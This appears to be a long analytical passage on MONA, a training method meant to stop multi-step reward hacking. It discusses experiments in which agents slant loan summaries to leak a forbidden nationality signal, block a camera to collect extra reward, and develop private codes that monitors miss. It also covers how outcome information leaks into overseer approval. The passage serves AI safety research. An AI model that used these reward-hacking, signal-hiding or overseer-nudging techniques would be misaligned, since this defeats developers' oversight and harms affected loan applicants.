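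A human overseer could be in the same position. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who personally finished an episode and based approval on the resulting reward would be very unlikely to complete some hacks but might complete others without realising it. The agent would then have an incentive to carry out the first part of a hack and nudge the overseer into doing the rest. They cite the loan result as an example of this failure, although a model made the decisions in that experiment, not a person.

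Farquhar and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, so it has passed peer review, but the roll-out finding comes from one invented two-step task and a single model family. The data also offered an unusually strong temptation, because nationality predicted the label perfectly, and real data would seldom contain a forbidden clue that good. The experiment shows that grounded approval can bring a hack back under myopic optimisation, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

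### Whether the hack needs coordination

The roll-out result also casts doubt on the earlier comparison between ordinary RL and MONA. If a frozen model can complete the hack without training, the hack may not need coordination between the steps. It might then be a single-step hack, in which the agent only learns to write a slanted summary, and so a poor test of a method designed to prevent multi-step hacks.

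Farquhar and colleagues take up this objection in an appendix. They gave the summaries from each trained agent to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash, had it make the loan decisions, and compared its reward with the reward that the agent earned by deciding for itself. They call the result the learned decision advantage:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

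An advantage of zero means the frozen model decides as well as the agent from the same summaries, so the reward doesn't depend on how training has changed the agent's decisions. A high advantage means much of the agent's reward depends on the agent, rather than the frozen model, making the decision.

For the MONA agent, the advantage was about 50%. Since that agent earned roughly 0.4, the frozen model must have earned roughly 0.2 from its summaries, which corresponds to being right about 60% of the time. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and learned how best to use them at the decision step, while the frozen model had not been trained on that step.

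The ordinary RL agent's advantage started low and gradually rose to about MONA's level. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the agent learned two hacks in turn. The first exploited how an untrained model already reads a summary and needed little coordination. The second was a better code that the agent's own decision step had learned to interpret, but it helped the frozen model less. On this account, the objection holds only for the early part of training.

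The measure shows only how much the reward depends on a trained decision maker. It can't identify a hack by itself, since MONA scores high on it without hacking. The evidence that the ordinary RL agent was passing nationality on comes from the test with altered applications, so the two results have to be read together.

Coordination can also be hard to learn even when it would benefit the agents. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment, Auction, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them, so the two could have taken turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried several ways of doing this, including opening bids that secretly signalled their limits, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which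 involved several agents and much longer episodes, and call the results inconclusive.

The researchers call the early loan hack "single-step", in quotation marks, because the agent only has to learn to slant the summary. But the reward still comes one step later, when someone acts on that summary. For MONA, the timing of the reward matters more than whether the decision maker has learned to cooperate. When the monitor supplied the approval, the reward for the decision never reached the summary step, so MONA gave the agent no reason to learn either version of the hack.

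Approval from the frozen model did carry that reward back to the summary step, and it reinforced the kind of hack that needs no coordination. It could not directly reward a code that only the trained agent understood. However, the agent's decision step was still learning from its own reward of +1 or −1, so once the summaries contained traces of nationality, the agent would learn to use them. This is ordinary one-step learning and requires no further leak. A developer who let outcomes influence the approval for the summary could end up with two steps that work together, even though training never rewarded them jointly.

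### How much leakage is enough

The experiment compared approval from a monitor with approval from a roll-out and did not vary a weight between them. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from the paper, gives some idea of what a mixture would do. Suppose the approval for a summary is

$$r^A = (1-w)\,J + w\,R$$

where $J$ is the overseer's own judgement of the summary, $R$ is the reward that the decision really earns, and $w$ is the weight on the outcome. Compared with a neutral summary, a slanted one costs $c$ in judgement and gains $g$ in expected reward. Its approval is therefore higher by

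$$-(1-w)\,c + w\,g$$

This is positive, and training favours the slanted summary, when

$$w > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The loan task provides plausible values for $g$ and $c$. Using nationality raises the ceiling from 0.4 to 1.0, so let $g = 0.6$. Each extra point on the monitor's ten-point scale carries a penalty of 0.1, so let $c = 0.1$. The threshold is then $0.1/0.7$, or one seventh (about 14%). An overseer whose approval was 85% personal judgement and 15% outcome would already reward the slant.

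| Cost in judgement, $c$ | Gain in reward, $g$ | Slanted summary favoured when $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5/11 (about 0.45) |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 (about 0.33) |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/7 (about 0.14) |
| 0.002 | 0.6 | 1/301 (about 0.003) |

The last row uses the upper limit on the average penalty that the monitor gave. If the overseer can barely tell a slanted summary from a neutral one, a third of one percent of outcome in the approval is enough to favour the hack. As $c$ approaches zero, so does the threshold, and at zero any leakage favours the hack. This is an uncomfortable result for MONA, because it is meant for hacks that the overseer can't detect, and $c$ is smallest for those hacks. The overseer's judgement offers some protection against leakage only where it would have caught part of the problem anyway. The threshold in the earlier camera example was a much safer 0.41 because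 $c$ was 0.7 and $g$ was 1.

The formula treats the slant as all or nothing, but an agent can also slant a summary a little. Let $x$ be the degree of slant, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the gain grows in proportion to $x$ while the cost grows with its square, because an overseer overlooks slight shading and objects to heavy bias. With the same values at full slant, the change in approval is

$$-(1-w)\,0.1\,x^2 + w\,0.6\,x$$

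which is positive for a small enough $x$ whenever $w$ is above zero. At $w = 0.05$, well below the threshold of one seventh, approval is highest at $x \approx 0.16$. Under these assumptions, a developer who kept the outcome's weight below the threshold would still get a mild version of the hack, and a mild slant would be harder to notice than a full one.

These figures only show which summary earns more approval on average. Training may not find that summary, because random variation between episodes can hide a very small advantage, and the agent has to try the slant before training can reinforce it. A low weight may therefore delay a hack or prevent it in practice, but a developer can't rely on that without knowing how long training will run and what the agent is likely to try.

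## Six ways to build approval, from insulated to fully outcome-based

The loan experiment compared two sources of approval, but Farquhar and colleagues describe six, listed in "roughly decreasing order of safety benefit". In the first, overseers rely entirely on their own understanding, while in the last they wait for the real result, which turns the method into ordinary RL. The researchers expect approval that depends more on outcomes to generally bring higher recorded reward and less safety, assuming perfect optimisation, where training finds the best policy for its objective.

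One applicant from the loan data can show how the six differ. She is a 31-year-old English salesperson who earns $32,977 a year and spends $31,249, which leaves her $1,728. A lender judging by cash flow would accept her. But every English applicant in the data has the label "reject", so hers must be one of the labels that the program reversed. The agent can write a neutral summary that reports her surplus, or a slanted one that dwells on her thin margin and unknown job history. The decision earns −1 if the neutral summary leads to an acceptance and +1 if the slanted one leads to a rejection. This example is simplified, since in the real data the agent called her low net income significant and rejected her even at the start of training.

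### Approval from the overseer's own understanding

In the most restrictive construction, which could be called own-plan approval, overseers look at the agent's action, predict how they would complete the episode themselves from there, and approve the action if it would help them. The score depends only on the overseer's expectations about their own next steps, not on any actual outcome.

In the salesperson's case, the overseer asks whether they could decide fairly from the summary. The neutral version lists the salesperson's income and expenses, which is all the overseer needs. The slanted version may contain the same figures, but its hints don't help an overseer who intends to decide on cash flow. The neutral summary therefore scores at least as well, and higher if the overseer dislikes the hints.

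Own-plan approval does little to encourage multi-step hacks, because the first half of a hack is worthless to an overseer who would never carry out the second half. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The drawback is that the agent gets no credit for starting a plan that the overseer couldn't finish. For example, a club-level Go player who scored moves this way would mark down a move that only a champion could follow up.

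Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative. In their next construction, a value judgement, overseers still use only their own understanding and don't see what the agent does next, but they assume that it will carry on. They can therefore approve a step that they couldn't follow up themselves, provided they can see why it would be useful.

The researchers expect value judgement to often be the right choice, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising one and carrying it out. For example, Lindner told Filan that when he advises students, he often recognises a research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it. An agent that learned from such judgements might therefore become a much better researcher than the person judging it.

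Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that move 37 was as baffling as the MONA paper suggests. Human players would not have chosen it, but Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated the move might have scored it well enough for an agent to learn it. Filan thought some of the opening moves that Go programs have discovered would be harder for an overseer to approve, because they look bad until a player has followed them for about ten moves.

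In the loan task, an overseer making a value judgement would ask whether the summary helps its reader decide fairly. This again favours the neutral version. The overseer could prefer the slanted one only if they foresaw the higher reward without noticing how the agent would get it.

That mistake is easier to make when the overseer assumes that the agent will continue. Filan gave an example, which he attributed to Richard Ngo, a researcher who criticised short-sighted training in 2020. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the rest, which turns into pro-AI propaganda, but notices only that the book would sell well and approves the paragraph. Under own-plan approval, the overseer would have imagined writing the rest themselves, probably without the propaganda. Lindner accepted that a policy like this could score best under MONA, but he doubted that training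 would produce it, because the argument seems to start with an agent that already plans to mislead its overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their main experiments used value judgement, but the approval in those experiments was narrower than that. The loan monitor looked only for references to nationality, and the instructions for the test rater mentioned only validity and correctness. Neither had to estimate how useful a step would be overall. Lindner said the obvious addition to the loan task would be a rater that checks whether the summary includes everything relevant, but the team found they didn't need one. Each application contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of them. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries. Camera Dropbox didn't use value judgement, because its approval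 came from the calculated value of a fixed policy. The experiments support narrow checks on short tasks, but they don't show how well people can judge the value of an agent's longer plans.

### Approval from a stronger predictor

In delegated prediction, an overseer who can't judge a plan asks a more powerful predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where traders bet on a result and the price serves as a forecast. The question is the same as in own-plan approval or value judgement. The agent can then earn approval for plans that make sense to the predictor, even if the overseer doesn't understand them.

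The episode doesn't have to continue for the overseer to give a score, so the score need not include any actual outcome. A good forecast still supplies much of the information the outcome would have provided. The forecast also gives the overseer what economists call a principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone acting on your behalf to pursue your goals and not just the goal you pay them for.

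Suppose a market forecasts the reward for the loan decision. Traders who see a neutral summary forecast a reward of about 0.4, the most that can be earned from cash flow. If they see a gloomy summary and have worked out what the gloomy tone signals, their forecast can approach 1.0. Traders have no reason to mention that the agent is using nationality, because the market pays them only for accurate forecasts. The overseer sees the higher forecast and approves the slanted summary. Farquhar and colleagues use a case like this to explain why they place delegated prediction below value judgement.

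A research team might do better, since the overseer can ask it whether the summary is fair and read its reasons. Delegated prediction can thus be set up in quite different ways, and the hacks it rewards depend on what the overseer asks and how much explanation comes with the answer. The useful plans it loses are those whose value even the stronger predictor can't foresee.

### Approval from finishing the episode

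The other three constructions replace the forecast with a result. In an overseer roll-out, the overseer finishes the episode in an accurate simulator or the real environment and sets the approval based on the resulting reward. In the loan experiment, the frozen model was the overseer, so a slanted summary that made it reject the salesperson would earn more approval than a neutral one that made it accept her.

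The only hacks still rewarded are those the overseer might complete by accident. As with own-plan approval, the agent gets no credit for starting a plan the overseer couldn't complete, but it can get credit for a step whose benefit the overseer hadn't expected, because the benefit appears as the overseer plays on. Some of the strange Go openings could therefore earn approval. Filan suggested using a program about as good as a strong amateur to score the moves of an agent in training, perhaps with some look-ahead, and then measuring how much better than the amateur the agent became.

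In an agent roll-out, the agent finishes the episode in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the simulated consequences. If the simulator is perfect, the agent's incentives are similar to those under ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues say that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL inside the simulator.

Any protection comes from features missing from the simulator. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. If nobody in the simulated world paid ransoms, a roll-out there would not reward this plan, but it would not reward an honest plan that relied on missing features either. In the loan task, a simulator could leave out almost nothing, because an episode consists of a short text, a decision and a label. An agent roll-out would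 therefore reward the slanted summary. It would also reward a code that only the trained agent could read, which the frozen model's roll-out could not reward directly.

In the last method, the overseer lets the agent play the real episode to its end and sets the approval to the discounted sum of the later rewards. This recreates ordinary RL. Training can again reinforce any hack that increases reward, including hacks that exploit features of the real world. The agent can also still find any useful strategy that ordinary RL could, so it could learn move 37 even if every human thought it was a blunder.

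| Construction | Outcome information in the score | Summary that scores higher | Multi-step hacks that training may reward | Useful strategies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-plan approval | None | Neutral, or a tie | Hacks the overseer would plan without recognising them | Plans the overseer couldn't finish |
| Value judgement | None beyond what the overseer can foresee and understand | Neutral, unless the overseer foresees the reward and misses the slant | Hacks with a visible payoff and an unnoticed method | Plans whose value the overseer can't see |
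| Delegated prediction | A better-informed forecast | Slanted, if the forecast covers only reward | Hacks the predictor foresees and doesn't report | Plans the predictor can't foresee |
| Overseer roll-out | The reward the overseer gets by finishing | Slanted | Hacks the overseer completes by accident | Plans the overseer couldn't finish |
| Agent roll-out | The reward the agent gets in a simulator | Slanted | Hacks that work in the simulator | Plans that need features missing from the simulator |
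| Recreated RL | The real later rewards | Slanted | Any hack that pays | None |

The loan experiment directly supports two entries in the summaries column. The slant appeared when approval came from the frozen model's roll-out, and also under ordinary RL, which is what the last construction amounts to. The experiment's monitor partly supports the entry for value judgement, but it checked for only one fault. The other entries follow from how each construction produces its scores.

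### Who continues, and how well the result is known

The list changes two things at once. One is who continues the episode after the action, the overseer or the agent. The other is how accurately the overseer knows the result of that continuation. Separating them turns the list into a grid:

| Source of knowledge about the result | Overseer continues | Agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own understanding | Own-plan approval | Value judgement |
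| A stronger predictor | Delegated prediction | Delegated prediction |
| A simulator | Overseer roll-out | Agent roll-out |
| The real environment | Overseer roll-out | Recreated RL |

Delegated prediction appears twice because the predictor can forecast either continuation. The overseer roll-out appears twice because, in the paper, it can happen in a simulator or in reality.

The reasoning behind the list gives some support to comparisons along a row or down a column. If two constructions use the same source of knowledge, the one where the overseer continues is probably safer, because the agent is more likely to finish a hack it has started. If the same player continues in both, the one with better knowledge of the result lets more of a hack's payoff into the score. But a single list also has to rank constructions that differ in both respects. For example, it places value judgement above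 the overseer roll-out, which has the safer player but the more dangerous knowledge.

Two of the paper's experiments show that accurate knowledge is not always dangerous. In Camera Dropbox, approval was the exact expected reward if a policy that does the task as intended took over. Lindner told Filan that the team calculated this using the flawed reward, which is given for every box. The overseer thus had perfect knowledge of a result measured by the wrong standard. MONA still avoided the hack because the policy taking over would never push in the second box. The loan roll-out also used the actual reward from another player's continuation, and the hack returned. Both experiments belong with the overseer roll-out on the grid, but they differ in whether the player who takes over would complete the hack.

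Adding random noise to the approval did not make it safer either. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Camera Dropbox and found that the agent did the intended task less consistently. Even when the noise was large, they could still find an optimisation horizon that gave good performance without hacking. Lindner put the workable range at about five to fifteen steps, and said that noise had done much less harm than he expected. With very noisy approval (a standard deviation of 0.9, when a box is worth 1), the agent was worse at avoiding the hack than with no approval at all, presumably because the random scores sometimes favoured the wrong move.

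Lindner cautioned that random noise is a fairly harmless kind of error. Human overseers make systematic mistakes, some of which might regularly favour the first step of a hack. We can therefore infer little from the noise results about how a consistently mistaken overseer would do, but they are evidence against the idea that approval becomes safer just because it predicts the outcome less well.

The paper's two performance theorems also separate the variables. Both assume that the overseer knows the exact expected reward, but the first assumes that the best possible policy takes over, while the second assumes that an expert does. Only the first guarantees that MONA finds an optimal policy, so the difference in guarantees comes entirely from who takes over.

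### When the order changes

A simple calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how the two variables work together. Suppose the first step of a hack gives up $c$ in ordinary usefulness, and the completed hack would add $g$ to the later reward. Let $q$ be the probability that whoever continues completes the hack. Let $k$ be the share of the resulting gain that reaches the approval, from 0 if the overseer foresees none of it to 1 if the score includes the full reward. The first step of the hack then earns more approval than an honest step when

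$$k\,q\,g > c \qquad \text{or} \qquad k\,q > \frac{c}{g}$$

Because $k$ and $q$ are multiplied, the approval is safe if either is close to zero. The overseer can know the result perfectly and the approval is still safe if the player who continues would never finish the hack. It is also safe if the overseer assumes that a scheming agent will continue but foresees none of the gain from its scheme.

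The loan task contained two hacks that differ in $q$. One was a gloomy tone, which influences almost any reader. The other was a code that the ordinary RL agent developed later in training, which its own decision step could interpret better than the frozen model could. For simplicity, suppose that only the trained agent can read the code. The following values are invented. For the tone, let $q$ be 0.8 if the overseer continues the episode and 0.9 if the agent does. For the code, let $q$ be 0.02 and 0.9 respectively. Let $k$ be 0.1 for the overseer's own understanding, 0.7 for a prediction market that forecasts what happens if the agent continues, and 1 for anything that plays the episode out.

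| Construction | $k$ | $kq$ for the gloomy tone | $kq$ for the private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-plan approval | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Value judgement | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Delegated prediction | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Overseer roll-out | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Agent roll-out | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recreated RL | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With $c = 0.1$ and $g = 0.6$, as in the earlier loan calculation, training favours the hack when $kq$ exceeds one sixth, or about 0.17. For the gloomy tone, the numbers rise down the table, so the paper's order holds. For the private code, the overseer roll-out becomes safer than either value judgement or delegated prediction. Its number stays well below the threshold, while the number for delegated prediction is far above it.

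The best order therefore depends on which hacks a developer fears most. If overseers are likely to complete a hack by accident, the developer should avoid having them play out the episode. If the worst hacks are elaborate schemes that only the agent could finish, an overseer roll-out may be safer than a market's forecast of what the agent will achieve. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of hack the agent will find, and an agent can raise $q$ if it can nudge the overseer towards the moves that complete the hack. This is a good reason to prefer constructions in which $k$ is small, and it somewhat supports the paper's preference for the overseer's own understanding.

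The value of $k$ also depends on whether the overseer examines the path as well as the result. An overseer who watches a roll-out may refuse to approve a high reward that came from blocking a camera. Watching would have helped much less in the loan task, because the overseer would have seen a cautious summary followed by a rejection, which looks like normal lending unless they compare many applicants.

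### The conjecture of steady decline

The paper's wording allows for such exceptions, since it calls the order rough and leaves mapping the range in a realistic setting to later work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, restates the order as a stronger conjecture, that safety declines monotonically, never improving, as approval depends more on achieved outcomes. Heath attributes this conjecture to Farquhar and colleagues, although they claim only a general tendency under perfect optimisation. The private code is a possible counterexample to the stronger version, because moving from a market's forecast to an overseer roll-out would make approval more dependent on an achieved outcome and also safer against that hack.

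Heath's experiments compare exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified and learned approval in Camera Dropbox. They don't settle the question, because they mostly vary the quality of the approval and not who finishes the episode. In a small pilot, learned approval led to no observed hacking, but the agent also failed at most of the task. Heath suggests the overseer roll-out and the agent roll-out for future work.

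As of October 2026, the loan roll-out seems to be the only published experiment under MONA on any of the three middle constructions (delegated prediction, the overseer roll-out and the agent roll-out). It used a frozen model in place of a human overseer and compared it with only one other source of approval. To test the order properly, researchers would need to change the two variables separately. They could score the same loan summaries using roll-outs by the frozen model and by the current agent, then repeat both with forecasts in place of the actual decisions.

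## Approval from accurate predictors and outcome-trained models

An overseer who never looks at outcomes can still score actions by them if the overseer relies on predictions of those outcomes. The predictions might come from a prediction market, an exact calculation, or a model trained on the outcomes of earlier episodes. A developer who checks only whether the overseer saw the outcome will miss this leak.

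### Prediction markets

In their January 2025 blog post, Farquhar and colleagues include prediction markets, large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research among the acceptable ways to arrive at approval. They also allow markets in the paper, where they name "the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world" as the main thing to avoid. But later in the paper they warn that a market could reward the hidden nationality signal in the loan task.

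About three months after publishing the paper, the team took the firmer position that an overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future and then rate the predicted outcome. That would bring back the incentive to set up outcomes that people rate highly but would not want. In June, Lindner told Filan that a perfect simulator and a prediction market would leak future reward in the same way.

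The change seems to be mostly in emphasis. The warning was probably in the paper from the start, because a reply under the blog post refers to it. A reader had objected that traders might correctly guess that the agent's steps would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome, without understanding how. The person who replied agreed that one can no longer say that individual humans understand the strategy when the overseer is a market.

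The permission and the warning are compatible if they concern different kinds of dependence. Approval that copies a market price depends on the outcome predictively but not causally. The January list allows too much as written because it does not make this distinction.

An overseer could use a market more carefully by having traders forecast whether a panel would call the episode fair after reviewing all of it. But if the panel would miss the slant, traders would predict that the panel would call the episode fair.

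Lindner thought a market might still work if every trader, like the overseer, failed to consider the hack. That condition is hard to maintain, because traders who notice what others miss make money. Suppose traders bet on whether the loan decision will match the label each time the agent submits a slanted summary, and the slant always works. Most traders put the chance of a match at 70%, based on cash flow. One trader, who starts with 1% of the money, has noticed the pattern and puts it at 98%.

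If all the traders divide their money between the two possible results in proportion to these chances, each settled bet multiplies the sharp trader's wealth relative to the others' by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. After 14 bets, that trader holds more than half the money, and the market's forecast has risen from about 70% to about 85%. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. The market prices each action without information about that action's outcome, but the outcomes of earlier actions determine how much each trader's opinion affects the price.

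### The argument from ideal approval

A perfect predictor is the limiting case. Farquhar and colleagues cover it in Theorem C.3, the result that MONA with ideal approval finds an optimal policy. The argument that this policy may be a hack has four premises:

1. The environment records a reward, and the policy $\pi^*$ earns as much of it as any policy can over the whole episode.
2. The approval for an action equals the later reward to expect if $\pi^*$ takes over from the next state.
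3. In every situation, training finds the action with the highest sum of present reward and approval.
4. The recorded reward is wrong, and every policy that earns the most of it is a hack.

Write $s'$ for the state that follows the action and $V^*(s')$ for the reward that $\pi^*$ would collect from there. Under the first three premises, the trained agent chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \Big( r^{I}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s')\big] \Big)$$

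This is the Bellman optimality criterion, the standard condition for an optimal policy, so the theorem's proof takes only a few lines. The fourth premise then implies that the agent hacks, even though training optimized only one step at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues don't include the fourth premise, so this conclusion is an inference from the theorem. But Filan made much the same point to Lindner, saying that MONA would be the same as ordinary RL if approval came from the actual reward's Q-function (the total reward expected from each action).

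The fourth premise needs the word "every" because if an honest policy earned exactly as much as the hack, the agent could learn either one. The second premise is the least realistic, since nobody can calculate $V^*$ for a task like running a business. $V^*$ is easy to calculate in Camera Dropbox, where we can also see how far the approval can fall short of ideal before the conclusion fails.

### The calculation in Camera Dropbox

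Most of Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox experiments use a four-by-four grid with one agent and two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner. The camera is just outside the bottom right corner and points along the bottom row towards the hole, so a box in that row can block its view. The agent starts in a random position from which it can get every box into the hole, and no box starts at the edge of the grid. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

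Besides earning a point for each box, the agent loses 0.01 for each step. Suppose that the intended task takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20 (the paper gives no such counts). The recorded rewards are then

$$1 - 8 \times 0.01 = 0.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 20 \times 0.01 = 1.80$$

The researchers' ideal reward keeps the same step penalty and subtracts a point for each box after the first. Under it, the honest episode still earns 0.92, but the hack earns −0.20. The recorded reward therefore ranks the two episodes in the wrong order.

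The fourth premise holds wherever the agent can complete the hack in time. Even a hack that takes all 50 steps earns 1.50, while an honest episode always earns less than 1.

Now suppose that the agent has pushed a box next to the hole in full view of the camera. It can push the box in, which ends the episode, or turn back to block the camera. Say that after it turns back, the best policy for the recorded reward would need 15 more steps to get both boxes in, while a policy that does the task as intended would need two more to return and push the first box in.

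| Action | Reward now | Approval if the best policy for the recorded reward takes over | Total | Approval if the intended policy takes over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box in | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Turn back | −0.01 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With ideal approval, turning back scores 0.85 higher than the alternative. The researchers' experiments used approval from the intended policy, under which turning back scores 0.02 lower because it wastes two steps.

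Approval does not have to be ideal to favour the hack. Turning back has the higher total as soon as its approval exceeds 1.00, so a predictor that forecast only 55% of the remaining 1.85 would be accurate enough. Earlier in the episode the margins are much smaller. If the agent first moves towards the hole instead of the camera, the best policy can still turn round and complete the hack two steps late, for 1.78 instead of 1.80. A slightly inaccurate predictor could easily get that comparison wrong, but the mistake would only delay the hack by two steps, so it is safer to assume that a rough forecast can teach a hack than to rely on forecast errors to prevent it.

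The overseer doesn't need to start with the value of the best policy either. According to Theorem C.4, the result about improving on an expert, an agent that optimises one step against the value of some policy does at least as well as that policy. A developer can then recalculate the approval from the improved agent and train again. Repeating this is a standard method called policy iteration, which eventually reaches an optimal policy in a finite problem like Camera Dropbox.

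The agent would learn the hack backwards, starting from the last step. The policy first used to compute approval might never use a second box. But if the agent reaches a state where one box is already in the hole, the camera is still blocked and the other box is one push away, it earns 1 immediately for pushing that box in. In the next round, the step before that push gets higher approval as a result. After enough rounds, so does blocking the camera. In a real training run, this would happen only if the agent reached those late states often enough to learn from them. Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the policy they used to compute approval fixed.

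### Step rewards derived from final answers

Outside small games, developers can train a model to estimate later reward. Many already do something close to this when they train language models to reason. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. Labels for the steps are hard to get because having people check each step is slow and expensive.

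One early solution was Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes it as automatic labelling by a Monte Carlo estimate, which removes the human from each step but "remains anchored to the final target". Monte Carlo estimation here means repeating a roll-out and averaging the results. As *SCAN* (2025) explains the procedure, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution several times from the step in question. If it makes $N$ attempts, the score for step $t$ is

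$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{\text{number of attempts that reach the correct final answer}}{N}$$

The expected value of this score is the completer's chance of success from that step, so it is the same quantity as the approval in the loan roll-out, with the completer replacing the frozen loan model and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

*SCAN* points out that the score does not measure whether the step is correct. For example, if a step contains a sign error and the completer repairs it in five attempts out of eight, the wrong step scores 0.625. A correct but unusual step scores only 0.25 if the completer can finish properly from it in two attempts out of eight. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct overestimates that arise when the completer reflects on its work, and notes that the labels depend heavily on which model does the completing.

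A developer then trains the process reward model to predict these scores from the text. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 200,000 solution attempts at problems from two mathematics collections, MATH500 and GSM8K. The training target is the Monte Carlo estimate itself, a number from 0 to 1. The trained model can score a new step from its text alone, without roll-outs or answer checks, but the score is still an estimate of how often the completer would succeed.

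Besides Monte Carlo estimation, *FreePRM* (2025) lists binary search, credit assignment and outcome reward models as ways to label steps by working backwards from an outcome. It also describes OVM, which uses only the correctness of final answers to train a model that predicts the value of an unfinished solution. PRIME, which the survey covers, derives step rewards from outcome labels without a separate labelling stage, and keeps updating the reward model with new attempts by the agent in training. Using a model like that for approval would resemble the repeated rounds in the Camera Dropbox example, because the source of approval would be updated as the agent improved.

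*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TIPS, a method in which the outcome's influence is harder to see. The reward model first reasons about a solution in writing, then judges whether each step is valid and whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards it only when its verdict on the whole solution matches the true label. Its judgements of single steps receive no direct supervision, but they later serve as the step labels. This should favour careful checking if the model has to follow the steps to predict the result. But in a task like the loan experiment, a model could predict the result by recognising a slanted summary, and the training would not then teach it to call that summary invalid.

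Training on the final result alone may still involve hidden rewards for individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that standard GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm for language models, already contains a rich step-level reward signal. A score for each step is therefore not evidence that anyone judged the step on its merits.

Other process reward models do learn from judgements of the steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual supervised version, in which each solution is labelled with the position of its first wrong step. Later steps are not labelled because it is unclear what counts as a correct step after a mistake. A human or a language model can supply these labels, although the language model may itself have learned from outcomes. The survey reports that automatically generated labels can still be less reliable than human or language-model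 judgements, and that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can help. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer judged labels, even if they have no interest in MONA.

These methods are meant for different conditions than MONA. Most of them concern mathematics, where the correct answer is usually clear, so a model that predicts success is predicting something the developer wants. The agent might still reach the answer through bad reasoning, but it has little opportunity to tamper with the definition of success. The risk arises when the same technique is used where the final score is a flawed measure of what the developer wants. If a process reward model were trained on the loan roll-outs and could see both the application and the summary, it would probably learn to give high scores to gloomy summaries of English applicants. Nobody seems to have tried this under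 MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their rule against observing an action's consequences excludes methods such as Math-Shepherd. Read literally, the rule covers the roll-outs that produce the labels but not the trained model, which scores a new step without observing its consequences. The blog post's ban on step rewards worked out backwards from outcomes covers the model too. But the same passage permits prediction markets, which also turn past results into a forecast for a new action. Human traders may reason about the new action in a way that a reward model doesn't, but this does little to protect the approval from outcome leakage if the overseer sees only the price.

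### Training the overseer as well

A developer might also let an overseer learn from results while the agent is training. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post proposed having a weak but trusted model make decisions with advice from a stronger, untrusted model. The stronger model earns reward when the weaker one approves of its advice, and the weaker model gradually learns which advice works.

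One reply called this learning a nearly fatal problem, because a weaker model rewarded for solving the task will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer restrain it. The commenter answered that if the weaker model accepted everything, the stronger one would have no reason to suggest good ideas rather than impressive nonsense. Another reply predicted that the two models would instead settle into a pattern where the stronger one suggests the actions that earn the most reward and the weaker one carries them out.

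The commenter's answer seems right about a weaker model that accepts everything. But a weaker model that is still learning from results has a reason to be selective, and it learns to favour advice that earns reward, so its approval comes to predict reward. The commenter suggested limiting this effect by training the weaker model only a little. A later reply described this as safer than training it a lot, but "not a lot safer", and called for a better theoretical reason to trust it.

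### Ignorance and understanding

If MONA is safe with an overseer who foresees nothing but dangerous with one who forecasts reward accurately, it seems to depend on the overseer's ignorance. That would be a poor basis for a safety method, because developers want overseers to become better informed. Filan observed that MONA works in some cases because the overseer doesn't notice that an action would lead to high reward. Lindner hoped that an overseer imagining the future would not think of the hack, would not see why its first step leads to high reward, or would at least not consider the hack a good path.

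Farquhar and colleagues describe the foundation differently. They compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and say that MONA keeps the agent inside that area. On this account, the overseer only has to withhold approval from steps that make no sense to them, and doesn't have to recognise bad strategies.

An overseer who recognises the camera hack will mark it down too, so safety does not require the overseer to be ignorant of it. The difficult case is the partial knowledge that Filan described. Suppose an overseer has a reliable forecast that turning back from the hole in Camera Dropbox will earn another 1.85, but does not know why. If the overseer followed a rule to approve only steps whose usefulness they could explain, they would score the move as if they had never seen the forecast. The rule would still protect the approval when better predictors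 became available, as long as the overseer kept to it.

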